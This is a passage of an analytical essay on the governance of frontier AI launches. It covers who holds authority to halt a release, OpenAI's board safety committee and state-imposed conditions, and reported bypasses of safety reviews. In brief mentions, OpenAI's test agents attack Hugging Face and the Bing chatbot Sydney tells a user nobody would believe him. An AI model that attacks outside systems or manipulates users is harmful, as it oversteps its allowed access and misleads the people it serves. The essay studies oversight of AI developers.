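Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, compared the twelve companies' frameworks in much more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each score with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

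Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the overall score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

Governance had the largest gap between the median (20 per cent) and the ceiling (75 per cent). The researchers suggest that companies can borrow good governance from other industries but may still have to invent good ways to analyse the risks of frontier models. If so, unsolved science explains less of the low governance scores than of the other low scores, since a company can write down who may veto a launch without a better test for biological capabilities.

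Few of the twelve companies scored well on having an executive risk officer, a senior person whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median was zero, and the researchers do not credit Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI with such a role. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own procedures.

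These figures measure what companies had published. A company would score badly if it had a forceful safety chief but hadn't documented the role, and could score well if it described the role in detail but the officer never refused anything. The researchers say they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's 75 per cent score applies to an earlier policy. The scores are most useful as a guide to what outsiders could hold a company to, because outsiders can't tell whether the right person made the final decision if the framework doesn't specify who makes it.

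### Comparing the possible holders

To write the missing rule, a company would have to choose who holds halt authority. The main candidates have different strengths, which the table below roughly rates for a typical developer.

| Holder | Information | Independence from the launch | Speed | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch owner | Early and detailed, especially on the product | Very low | Immediate | Low |
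| Safety team | Best on the tests, weaker on the cost of delay | Moderate, if its managers don't also ship products | Hours or days | Low, unless a rule or contract provides it |
| Chief executive | Broad, but mostly in summary | Low | Hours | Moderate; only the board can remove them |
| Board committee | Mostly what management sends | High, if members have no stake in the launch | Days or weeks | High against management |

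No candidate does well in every column. The safety team knows most about the danger, but it depends on the management it may need to refuse. A board committee can refuse at less risk to itself, but it may not know that it should. Giving the safety team direct access to the committee would help with both problems, as long as the chief executive couldn't punish the team for using it.

OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 shows how much a safety team's position depends on management. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cyber, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff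 within existing teams had taken on areas such as biological and cyber risk.

A separate team can see how risks in different areas combine, and everyone knows whom to ask about a decision afterwards. But The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and that specialists who sit with the engineers can act on a problem sooner. Spreading specialists across engineering teams probably gives them better information but makes them somewhat less independent. They lose less independence if they answer to a head of safety, as OpenAI says they do, than if they answer to the managers who ship the model. Under either structure, management can change the arrangement again, so the team's authority depends on management's continued support.

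According to the same article, OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra in August. It could have been the safety staff, the panel or a chief executive who already favoured slowing down, so the episode is poor evidence that any one of them has the authority to decide.

### Why the launch owner is a poor holder

The launch owner seems a practical choice because they hear about problems early and can stop the launch with a single message. The drawback is the way the consequences of a mistake fall on them.

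Suppose that delaying a launch causes a loss of 10 and that a harmful launch would cause a loss of 1,000, counting everyone affected. If a delay would remove the danger, holding the launch is right when the probability of harm is above 1 per cent, because the expected loss from launching is then greater than 10. Now suppose that the launch owner bears the whole loss from a delay, through a missed target and an angry sales team, but only a tenth of the loss from a harmful launch, because most of the harm falls on strangers and the owner may have changed jobs by the time it happens. The owner compares a certain loss of 10 with a possible loss of 100, and holds the launch only if the probability of harm is above 10 per cent.

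At any risk between 1 and 10 per cent, the owner launches when they should wait. At 5 per cent, the launch has an expected harm of 50, five times the loss from delay, but the owner's share of that harm is only 5. Even an honest owner can make this mistake. If they also believe the risk is half its true size, they will hold only launches that are more than 20 per cent likely to cause harm.

The general formula is:

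**holding threshold = (share of delay cost borne × cost of delay) ÷ (share of harm borne × size of harm)**

The next table applies it to other people, using the same costs of 10 and 1,000.

| Decision-maker | Share of delay cost | Share of harm | Holds the launch above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every cost in full | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Launch owner | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Launch owner who would also lose a bonus worth 5 | 150% | 10% | 15% |
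| Chief executive who counts only the company's losses, which cannot exceed 300 | 100% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Reviewer with a tenth of each cost | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Reviewer who hardly notices delays | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

A good decision-maker needs to feel the losses from delay and from disaster in the right proportion, but doesn't need to bear all the losses from a disaster, which no individual could. A company could therefore correct the owner's threshold by cutting their share of the losses from delay to a tenth, for example by no longer judging them on the date. But this would defeat much of the purpose of having a launch owner, which is to make someone care about shipping on time. It is easier to leave the owner's incentives alone and give someone else the power to refuse a launch. The owner should still be able to stop a launch, as should anyone who spots a serious fault, but the company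 shouldn't rely on the owner to do it.

In the last row, a reviewer who hardly notices delays makes the opposite mistake, holding launches at a risk of 0.5 per cent even though the expected harm of 5 is smaller than the loss from waiting. Each such mistake wastes only 5, compared with 40 for the owner's mistake at a risk of 5 per cent, but small mistakes can add up. If a company has 90 launches a year with a risk of 0.5 per cent and 10 with a risk of 5 per cent, a reviewer who holds everything wastes 90 × 5 = 450, slightly more than the 10 × 40 = 400 wasted by an owner who approves everything.

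### Should the chief executive have the final say?

OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" reflects a legitimate worry about reviewers of this kind. A chief executive can weigh a test result against the consequences of delay, the company's finances and what competitors are doing, while a safety reviewer may see only the test result. Giving an executive the final say also makes one person accountable for the decision, whereas the members of a committee that approves a disastrous launch can each blame the others. A chief executive can also act quickly, whether to approve a launch or to stop one that the reviewers had passed.

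Accountability is a weaker argument for sole control than it looks. Naming one person helps only if somebody can impose consequences on that person that are large enough to affect the decision beforehand. A chief executive can lose their job and a company can lose everything it owns, but a disaster can do far more harm than that to other people. In the table, a chief executive who acts entirely in the company's interests still accepts a risk more than three times too high, because the company cannot lose more than 300. Accountability also doesn't require sole control. If the rules name a safety officer who can refuse a launch, the record will show who refused and who approved.

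The chief executive also may not have the fullest information. They receive a little from everyone, much of it through managers who want to launch. In the earlier example, Alder's chief executive read a file that the launch owner had prepared. A conscientious chief executive will get round this by questioning the evaluators directly, but the quality of the decision then depends on the habits of whoever has the job.

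The objection about needless delay is the hardest to answer, since a veto over every launch can be wasteful. A veto limited to the most dangerous launches wastes much less. In the company with 100 launches, suppose that testing puts 9 of the 10 riskier models and 9 of the 90 safer ones into a class that reviewers can block, and that the reviewers block all 18. The chief executive launches the rest. The company wastes 40 on the risky model that was launched and 9 × 5 = 45 on the safer ones that were blocked. The total is 85, compared with 400 if every model were launched and 450 if every model were blocked. This result depends on sorting the models well, which is one reason the launch owner and the chief executive should not control the classification.

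Letting executives have the final say therefore makes sense for ordinary launches, where the company can repair and pay for most mistakes. It is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, because the chief executive's incentives differ most from everyone else's when the harm is largest. A better rule for such models is to require approval from someone the chief executive cannot replace. Anthropic's special approval for marginal-risk cases comes closer to this than OpenAI's rules do, although it doesn't cover a very dangerous launch that doesn't rely on marginal risk.

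A company can also deal with a slow panel without letting the chief executive decide alone. The rules could give the panel ten working days to approve the launch, refuse it or name the test it still needs. If the panel did none of these, the case would go to the board committee, which would keep the panel from blocking a launch by inaction. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime, so the chief executive could not treat the panel's silence as permission.

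## OpenAI's board committee with the power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive and can, on paper, stop a launch. It is a small group of directors from the nonprofit that controls the company. Its powers are unusually well documented because two state attorneys general made them a condition of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and the committee's chair later testified in court about using them.

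### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 to advise the full board on safety. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman was also OpenAI's chief executive, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of a company he ran. Five senior employees also had seats, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, joined in June.

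The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, then recommended independent oversight, among other measures. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. The committee could now delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, but it would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone. When OpenAI (2025) described the same power the following February, it no longer mentioned the full board.

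| Date | Type of committee | Stated power over a launch | Chief executive's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Advisory, with directors and staff | Recommendations to the full board | Member |
| September 2024 | Independent, with directors only | Delay a release, "along with the full board" | Not a member |
| October 2025 | Part of the nonprofit, under agreements with two states | Require safeguards or halt a release | Not a member, but a director of the nonprofit |

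Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. Before the agreements, however, that authority rested on a decision by OpenAI's own board, which could have withdrawn it without telling anyone outside the company.

### The conditions set by California and Delaware

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could object to a deal that weakened the nonprofit's control. Each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

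The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes nearly the same condition, giving the committee "the power and authority to require mitigation measures", including a halt. Under both states' terms, the committee can do this "even" where OpenAI's risk thresholds would otherwise permit release. Management controls those thresholds, but the committee could still stop a model that passed every test in the Preparedness Framework.

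California also required a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right blocks a launch until the committee agrees, whereas a power to halt lets it go ahead unless the committee acts. If the contract covers every major launch, the committee has more power than under the Preparedness Framework, which describes the board as able only to reverse a decision that management has already made. The attorney general was to receive a copy of the contract, but it isn't public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, presumes that OpenAI has complied with this condition but notes that the company has disclosed nothing about the right.

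The memorandum binds the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which now operates as the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, is not a party. The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares that carries the sole right to appoint its directors, and it can also remove them. This control depends on keeping the special shares, which the nonprofit's board may decide to give up, and not on the size of the nonprofit's financial stake, which KPBS (2025) put at about 26 per cent after the restructuring.

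### What "safety and security" covers

Neither state published a list of the subjects that count as safety and security. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

The committee's remit also covers the company's practices in "model development and deployment", but its explicit power to halt concerns releases. Whether the committee could stop a training run or a dangerous internal test probably depends on the unpublished contract. This gap is serious because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

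On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to everything committee members do in that role. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain interpreted this as bringing all their decisions within the definition of "safety and security issues". On that reading, members may not consider profit once the committee takes up a launch. The rule doesn't specify which launches or incidents management must bring to the committee.

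Leaving out profit could change a decision considerably. In the earlier example, where a delay causes a loss of 10 and a harmful launch a loss of 1,000, someone who counts every loss would delay the launch if the risk of harm were above 1 per cent. If 8 of the 10 is lost profit and 2 is lost benefit to users, a director who counts only the mission would delay it at any risk above 0.2 per cent. The difference shrinks if directors decide that revenue serves the mission by paying for research, because much of the 8 would then count too.

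### Who could enforce a halt

If the company launched a model despite the committee's refusal, the nonprofit could presumably sue under the contract. It could also replace the company's directors, but the two boards share nearly all their members, so most of those voting would have to remove themselves or their colleagues. The board's removal of Altman in 2023, which turned out to be temporary, suggests that such a confrontation could be hard to win.

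California's attorney general could take the nonprofit to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the memorandum. The memorandum has no expiry date and can end only if both sides consent in writing. It gives nobody else an express right to enforce it, so an employee or customer who believed OpenAI had ignored the committee would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act. Delaware's summary of its conditions doesn't describe a procedure for disputes. To enforce the conditions, Delaware's attorney general would presumably rely on the office's role as representative of the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

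If management defied the committee's refusal to approve a release, the attorney general could argue that the committee no longer had the authority OpenAI had promised. That argument would be much harder to make if the committee had approved a dangerous model or never looked at it, since the memorandum doesn't specify when the committee must refuse. The nonprofit has to give advance notice before making material changes to the committee's authority, but it doesn't expressly need consent. Removing the power to halt releases altogether would probably breach the promise that the committee "will continue" to have it, but a smaller change, such as narrowing the list of launches it reviews, might not.

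Rob Bonta, the attorney general who signed the agreement, has since sued both the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Those laws don't depend on what the committee did or failed to do, so they may be easier to use than the memorandum.

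The suit also shows how hard it can be for an outside enforcer to find out what happened. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

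### Two formal requests for delay

When OpenAI restructured, one critic, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter had declined to discuss the committee's record because its proceedings are confidential, but in May 2026 he gave the first such evidence.

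Kolter was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

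This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. Launch dates have moved because of it, and the reference to a final review suggests that management waits for the committee before releasing at least some models. Asking questions may be the committee's most useful tool. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent supplies proof, and the committee can similarly ask for another test without declaring the model unsafe. Management has less reason to resist a question because it can answer without admitting a mistake.

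The testimony is weaker evidence that the committee can halt a release, because Kolter described requests. He used the same word in 2025, when he described the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Requested" may be a polite word for an order, particularly from a committee that everyone knows can order a halt. But management might also have agreed to the delays on their merits, in which case it would have agreed even if the committee were only advisory.

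The lack of pushback could again mean either that management accepts the committee's decisions as final or that the committee has never asked for a delay that management badly wanted to avoid. The public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or how they would have affected revenue. Not For Private Gain called it encouraging that the committee had been able to use its powers and rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases, but noted how little anyone knew about when and why the committee had acted.

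GPT-6 Astra would be a more informative case, because the model was commercially important and rated Critical for cyber capabilities. According to a TechCrunch report that Dmytro Sizov (2026) published in Ukrainian, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models like Astra. The public record doesn't show what evidence the committee saw, whether it set conditions or whether it played any part in the delay OpenAI announced in August, so the release could have followed either a demanding review or a brief one.

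### Whether the committee knows enough to refuse

Committee members have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo is chief executive of the question-and-answer company Quora. They judge models that OpenAI's staff have spent months testing, and much of what they know comes from those staff. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also meets regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams, so it can hear about any problems that leadership has played down.

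The restructuring gave Kolter better access by letting him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receive whatever information that board gets, including anything extra on safety. He can therefore learn about something that management tells the company's board but leaves out of a safety briefing, though this access doesn't help with a problem that management hasn't noticed or hasn't told either board about.

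If the committee had its own staff, they could look for such problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain's assessment, to which Calvin contributed, had found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. The assessment rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to provide the nonprofit with people and resources.

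OpenAI's leaders say safety work belongs inside the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. He had been asked about staff for safety research, and it would be wasteful for the nonprofit to duplicate OpenAI's laboratories. But checking someone else's test results takes far fewer people than running a research programme. The critics worry that Taylor's description leaves no room for the nonprofit's job of overseeing safety decisions.

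In Aghion and Tirole's model, a few full-time analysts could greatly reduce the launch owner's real authority without any change in the committee's formal powers. In the earlier example, the committee understood only one in five launches, and the launch owner had real authority over 72 per cent. If the analysts helped the committee understand one in two, the launch owner's share would fall to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent.

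The company must already provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. A lack of staff would therefore be partly the nonprofit's own choice. But company employees on loan might be reluctant to challenge managers they would later return to, so the committee would probably do better to hire some people directly.

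The Hugging Face incident raised the question of what the committee is told. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in their test environments weeks before the attack. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee about them or involved it in decisions to continue testing. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. The committee's judgement is in question if it knew about the earlier problems; if it didn't, it needed better information, and a stronger right to refuse would have made no difference.

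OpenAI has since brought in outside groups that might provide independent information. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. If these groups reported directly to the committee, its members could compare the groups' findings with management's.

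### Two boards with nine directors in common

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors not also on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to advance the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Shared directors have the advantage of knowing the company's plans without waiting for one board to brief the other.

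The critics object that these directors supervise decisions they may have helped make. A director who approved a launch strategy on the company's board may find it hard to question that strategy on the nonprofit's committee. The mission-only rule forbids them to consider shareholders' interests on safety, but it can't remove their earlier commitments or outside connections. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, D'Angelo, is on the committee, and his company is a major OpenAI customer.

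Delaware and California both gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring, until late October 2026, to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, did not count because they had joined both boards. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the committee, with only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. This meets Delaware's condition. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could conceivably mean someone already on the board when the agreement was signed. But even the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, published at the end of the first year, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement. It also calls the appointment the "bare minimum", because nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards.

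Christiano has technical knowledge the committee could use. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later worked on government evaluations of frontier models. He remains a government adviser, and in that role he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

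Christiano (2026) has also publicly disagreed with the industry's course, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave subjective estimates of that risk of 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He also wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took the issues. Someone with these views seems unlikely to approve a launch just to avoid conflict.

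How much difference one new member makes depends partly on how the committee votes, which OpenAI has not explained. Suppose a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board votes against an unsafe launch 90 per cent of the time, and a director on both boards does so 60 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats votes as independent, although real directors would influence each other. The table shows how often the committee would stop an unsafe launch if a decision took three votes.

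| Committee | Three votes needed to halt | Three votes needed to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, one only on the nonprofit's board | 60% | 91% |
| Five members, one only on the nonprofit's board | 79% | 79% |
| Five members, two only on the nonprofit's board | 88% | 88% |

A four-member committee can tie, which would block a launch that needs the committee's approval but allow one that the committee only has the power to halt. The wording of the unpublished contract could therefore have mattered more than any single appointment. A fifth member removes the ties. In this example, if the committee had only a power to halt, most of the benefit of a new member would come from having an odd number of votes, and choosing someone outside the company's board would add nine points. If the other four members have stayed, Christiano's arrival gives the committee five, but he and Kolter would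 still need one colleague from the company's board to win a majority.

### What OpenAI has yet to publish

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way because, although they have a few sentences of testimony from Kolter, they don't have the contract, the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, or an account of any particular review.

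OpenAI's first annual mission report would be an obvious place to provide one. Under the California memorandum, the company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. OpenAI was not known to have published one by late November 2026, about a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that the report covering its first year isn't yet late.

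Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the committee has delayed releases, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack and what staff it has. It also asks whether the committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. New shareholders would increase the pressure to launch on time, and the committee's approval right rests on a contract that these shareholders may not have seen.

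Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of why the committee held back a model could show attackers which safeguards were weak. OpenAI could still publish the month and length of each delay, the general type of risk, and whether management had recommended launching. That last detail would show whether the committee had ever stopped a launch that management wanted.

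## How launches bypass a gate or overrule it

A launch can get past a release gate in three main ways. In a bypass, the model never enters the review, so reviewers can't refuse it. In an override, reviewers object and someone with more power launches anyway. In a rule change, the company alters its standard so that a launch it would once have blocked can pass. Managers can also weaken the review without changing the rules, by editing its findings, shortening it or reassigning its staff.

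A bypass may leave no record, whereas a company usually announces a rule change and an override requires somebody to make a decision. Much of the evidence of bypasses therefore comes from former employees, court testimony and journalists' unnamed sources, and the companies dispute several of the accounts.

### A partner's test in India

Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review new models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. Under these processes, a model that reached a set capability threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

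In late 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with users in India. By late November, some were reporting its strange behaviour on Microsoft's own question forum, more than two months before the Western launch in February 2023, according to Futurism. Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot told one user, Gupta, that nobody would believe him. When he suggested sharing screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt". After the launch, the chatbot, code-named Sydney, alarmed a New York Times columnist in a similar way. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but users in India had reported similar behaviour before the launch.

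Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted in the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout after it found out. Nobody is known to have objected beforehand.

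Microsoft denied this at first. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the board's processes dated from 2021, though the board may have changed its name or form in between. Microsoft revised its denial after the article appeared, saying that the Bing tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand.

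Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it was his only specific complaint in the article. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, published by DeepLearning.AI, also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board. Microsoft's revised statement largely confirms that the tests used an early form of GPT-4 without prior review. Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board then did nothing to stop the wider rollout still rests on what he was told.

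A product team may not consider a limited test a release, even when members of the public take part. Microsoft's 2023 description covers "downstream deployment", which could include such a test, but does not specify how many users a deployment requires.

The same product also provides a reported case of an override. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. Microsoft controlled the search engine and went ahead, even though OpenAI knew the model best.

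### A model said to be exempt

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath about an attempt to bypass the company's safety board. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* saw her recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". By her account, she didn't accept the exemption and sent the model to the board anyway.

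The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the episode in a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors that year, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The heading refers to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the Deployment Safety Board.

The memo adds little independent support, because it and the testimony largely rest on one witness's account. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that part of the memo all came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but later realised he knew it only second-hand.

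Musk's lawyers went further, alleging that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. This conflicts with Murati's account that the model went to the board. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had been asked to assume the facts, so his testimony doesn't help establish what happened.

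When Altman testified the following week, a lawyer asked him about board members' accusations of dishonesty, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. He isn't known to have given a specific answer about the safety board. He may have honestly misunderstood legal advice, although Murati testified that she didn't believe him.

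Murati now runs a competing company, but her evidence wasn't uniformly hostile. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to explain more fully why they were removing him. The jury rejected Musk's suit later in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not decide whether Murati's account was true.

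Claiming an exemption is an easy way to bypass a gate because the claim relies on the authority of someone who isn't present. Murati could ask the lawyers herself, but a more junior employee might hesitate to check the chief executive's word, especially close to a launch. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives its Safety Advisory Group the final say when staff are unsure whether a model is covered, but this helps only if someone has doubts and raises them.

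Companies also make exemptions openly. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing tests of recent, powerful models. OpenAI's classification may have been correct under its own definition, but because the exemption was public, outsiders could dispute it. They did so again in 2026 over which safeguards OpenAI's rules required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

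OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without giving its board of directors a say. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release going ahead "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Her account shows a different weakness from Murati's. If no rule required the directors' approval, nobody had to invent an exemption for ChatGPT.

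### Editing what decision-makers read

Even a thorough model review can have no influence if its conclusions change before they reach the people who decide. The best-known allegation of this concerns Bard, the chatbot Google launched in March 2023 in response to ChatGPT.

Google's leadership wanted to launch Bard quickly, and the company released it as an experiment in March 2023. Grant and Weise reported in The New York Times in April 2023 that two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team had recommended blocking the release. According to the reporters' unnamed sources, the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed that recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the severity of the risks.

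Gennai told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had left out. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had decided a limited launch with more safeguards was appropriate.

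A director is entitled to correct mistakes, and the longer list of risks may have given the leaders better information about each risk. But the leaders wouldn't learn from Gennai's correction of the assumptions, or from the risks she added, that two reviewers thought the chatbot wasn't ready. If reviewers may describe risks but not recommend against a launch, the process is a documenting gate for them, whatever authority their director has.

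Google split up the Responsible Innovation team in early 2024, as Wired reported, and moved much of its work into the company's trust and safety organisation. The change came after Gennai left her post and isn't evidence about who was right about Bard.

OpenAI's directors also received an inaccurate account of a review, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

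If that account is correct, the safety board did its job, but the directors still lacked the information they needed to do theirs. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her evidence is about a wider pattern, not the enhancements specifically. Directors who receive the safety board's own record of its decisions don't have to rely on the chief executive's summary.

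### One week for the tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024. The company compressed its safety testing into one week to meet that date, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, which draws on a Washington Post report. Fortune (2024) cites unnamed sources who put the testing at nine days.

The Washington Post's sources were also mostly unnamed. They said members of the safety team had felt pressure from leaders to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful. A company representative said the Preparedness team had the full support of top executives.

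There is good evidence that the timetable was short, because OpenAI's side accepted the broad outline, but much less evidence that the short timetable hid a serious danger. In the system card it published that August, three months after the launch, OpenAI itself rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk overall, and its rules at the time allowed release at that level.

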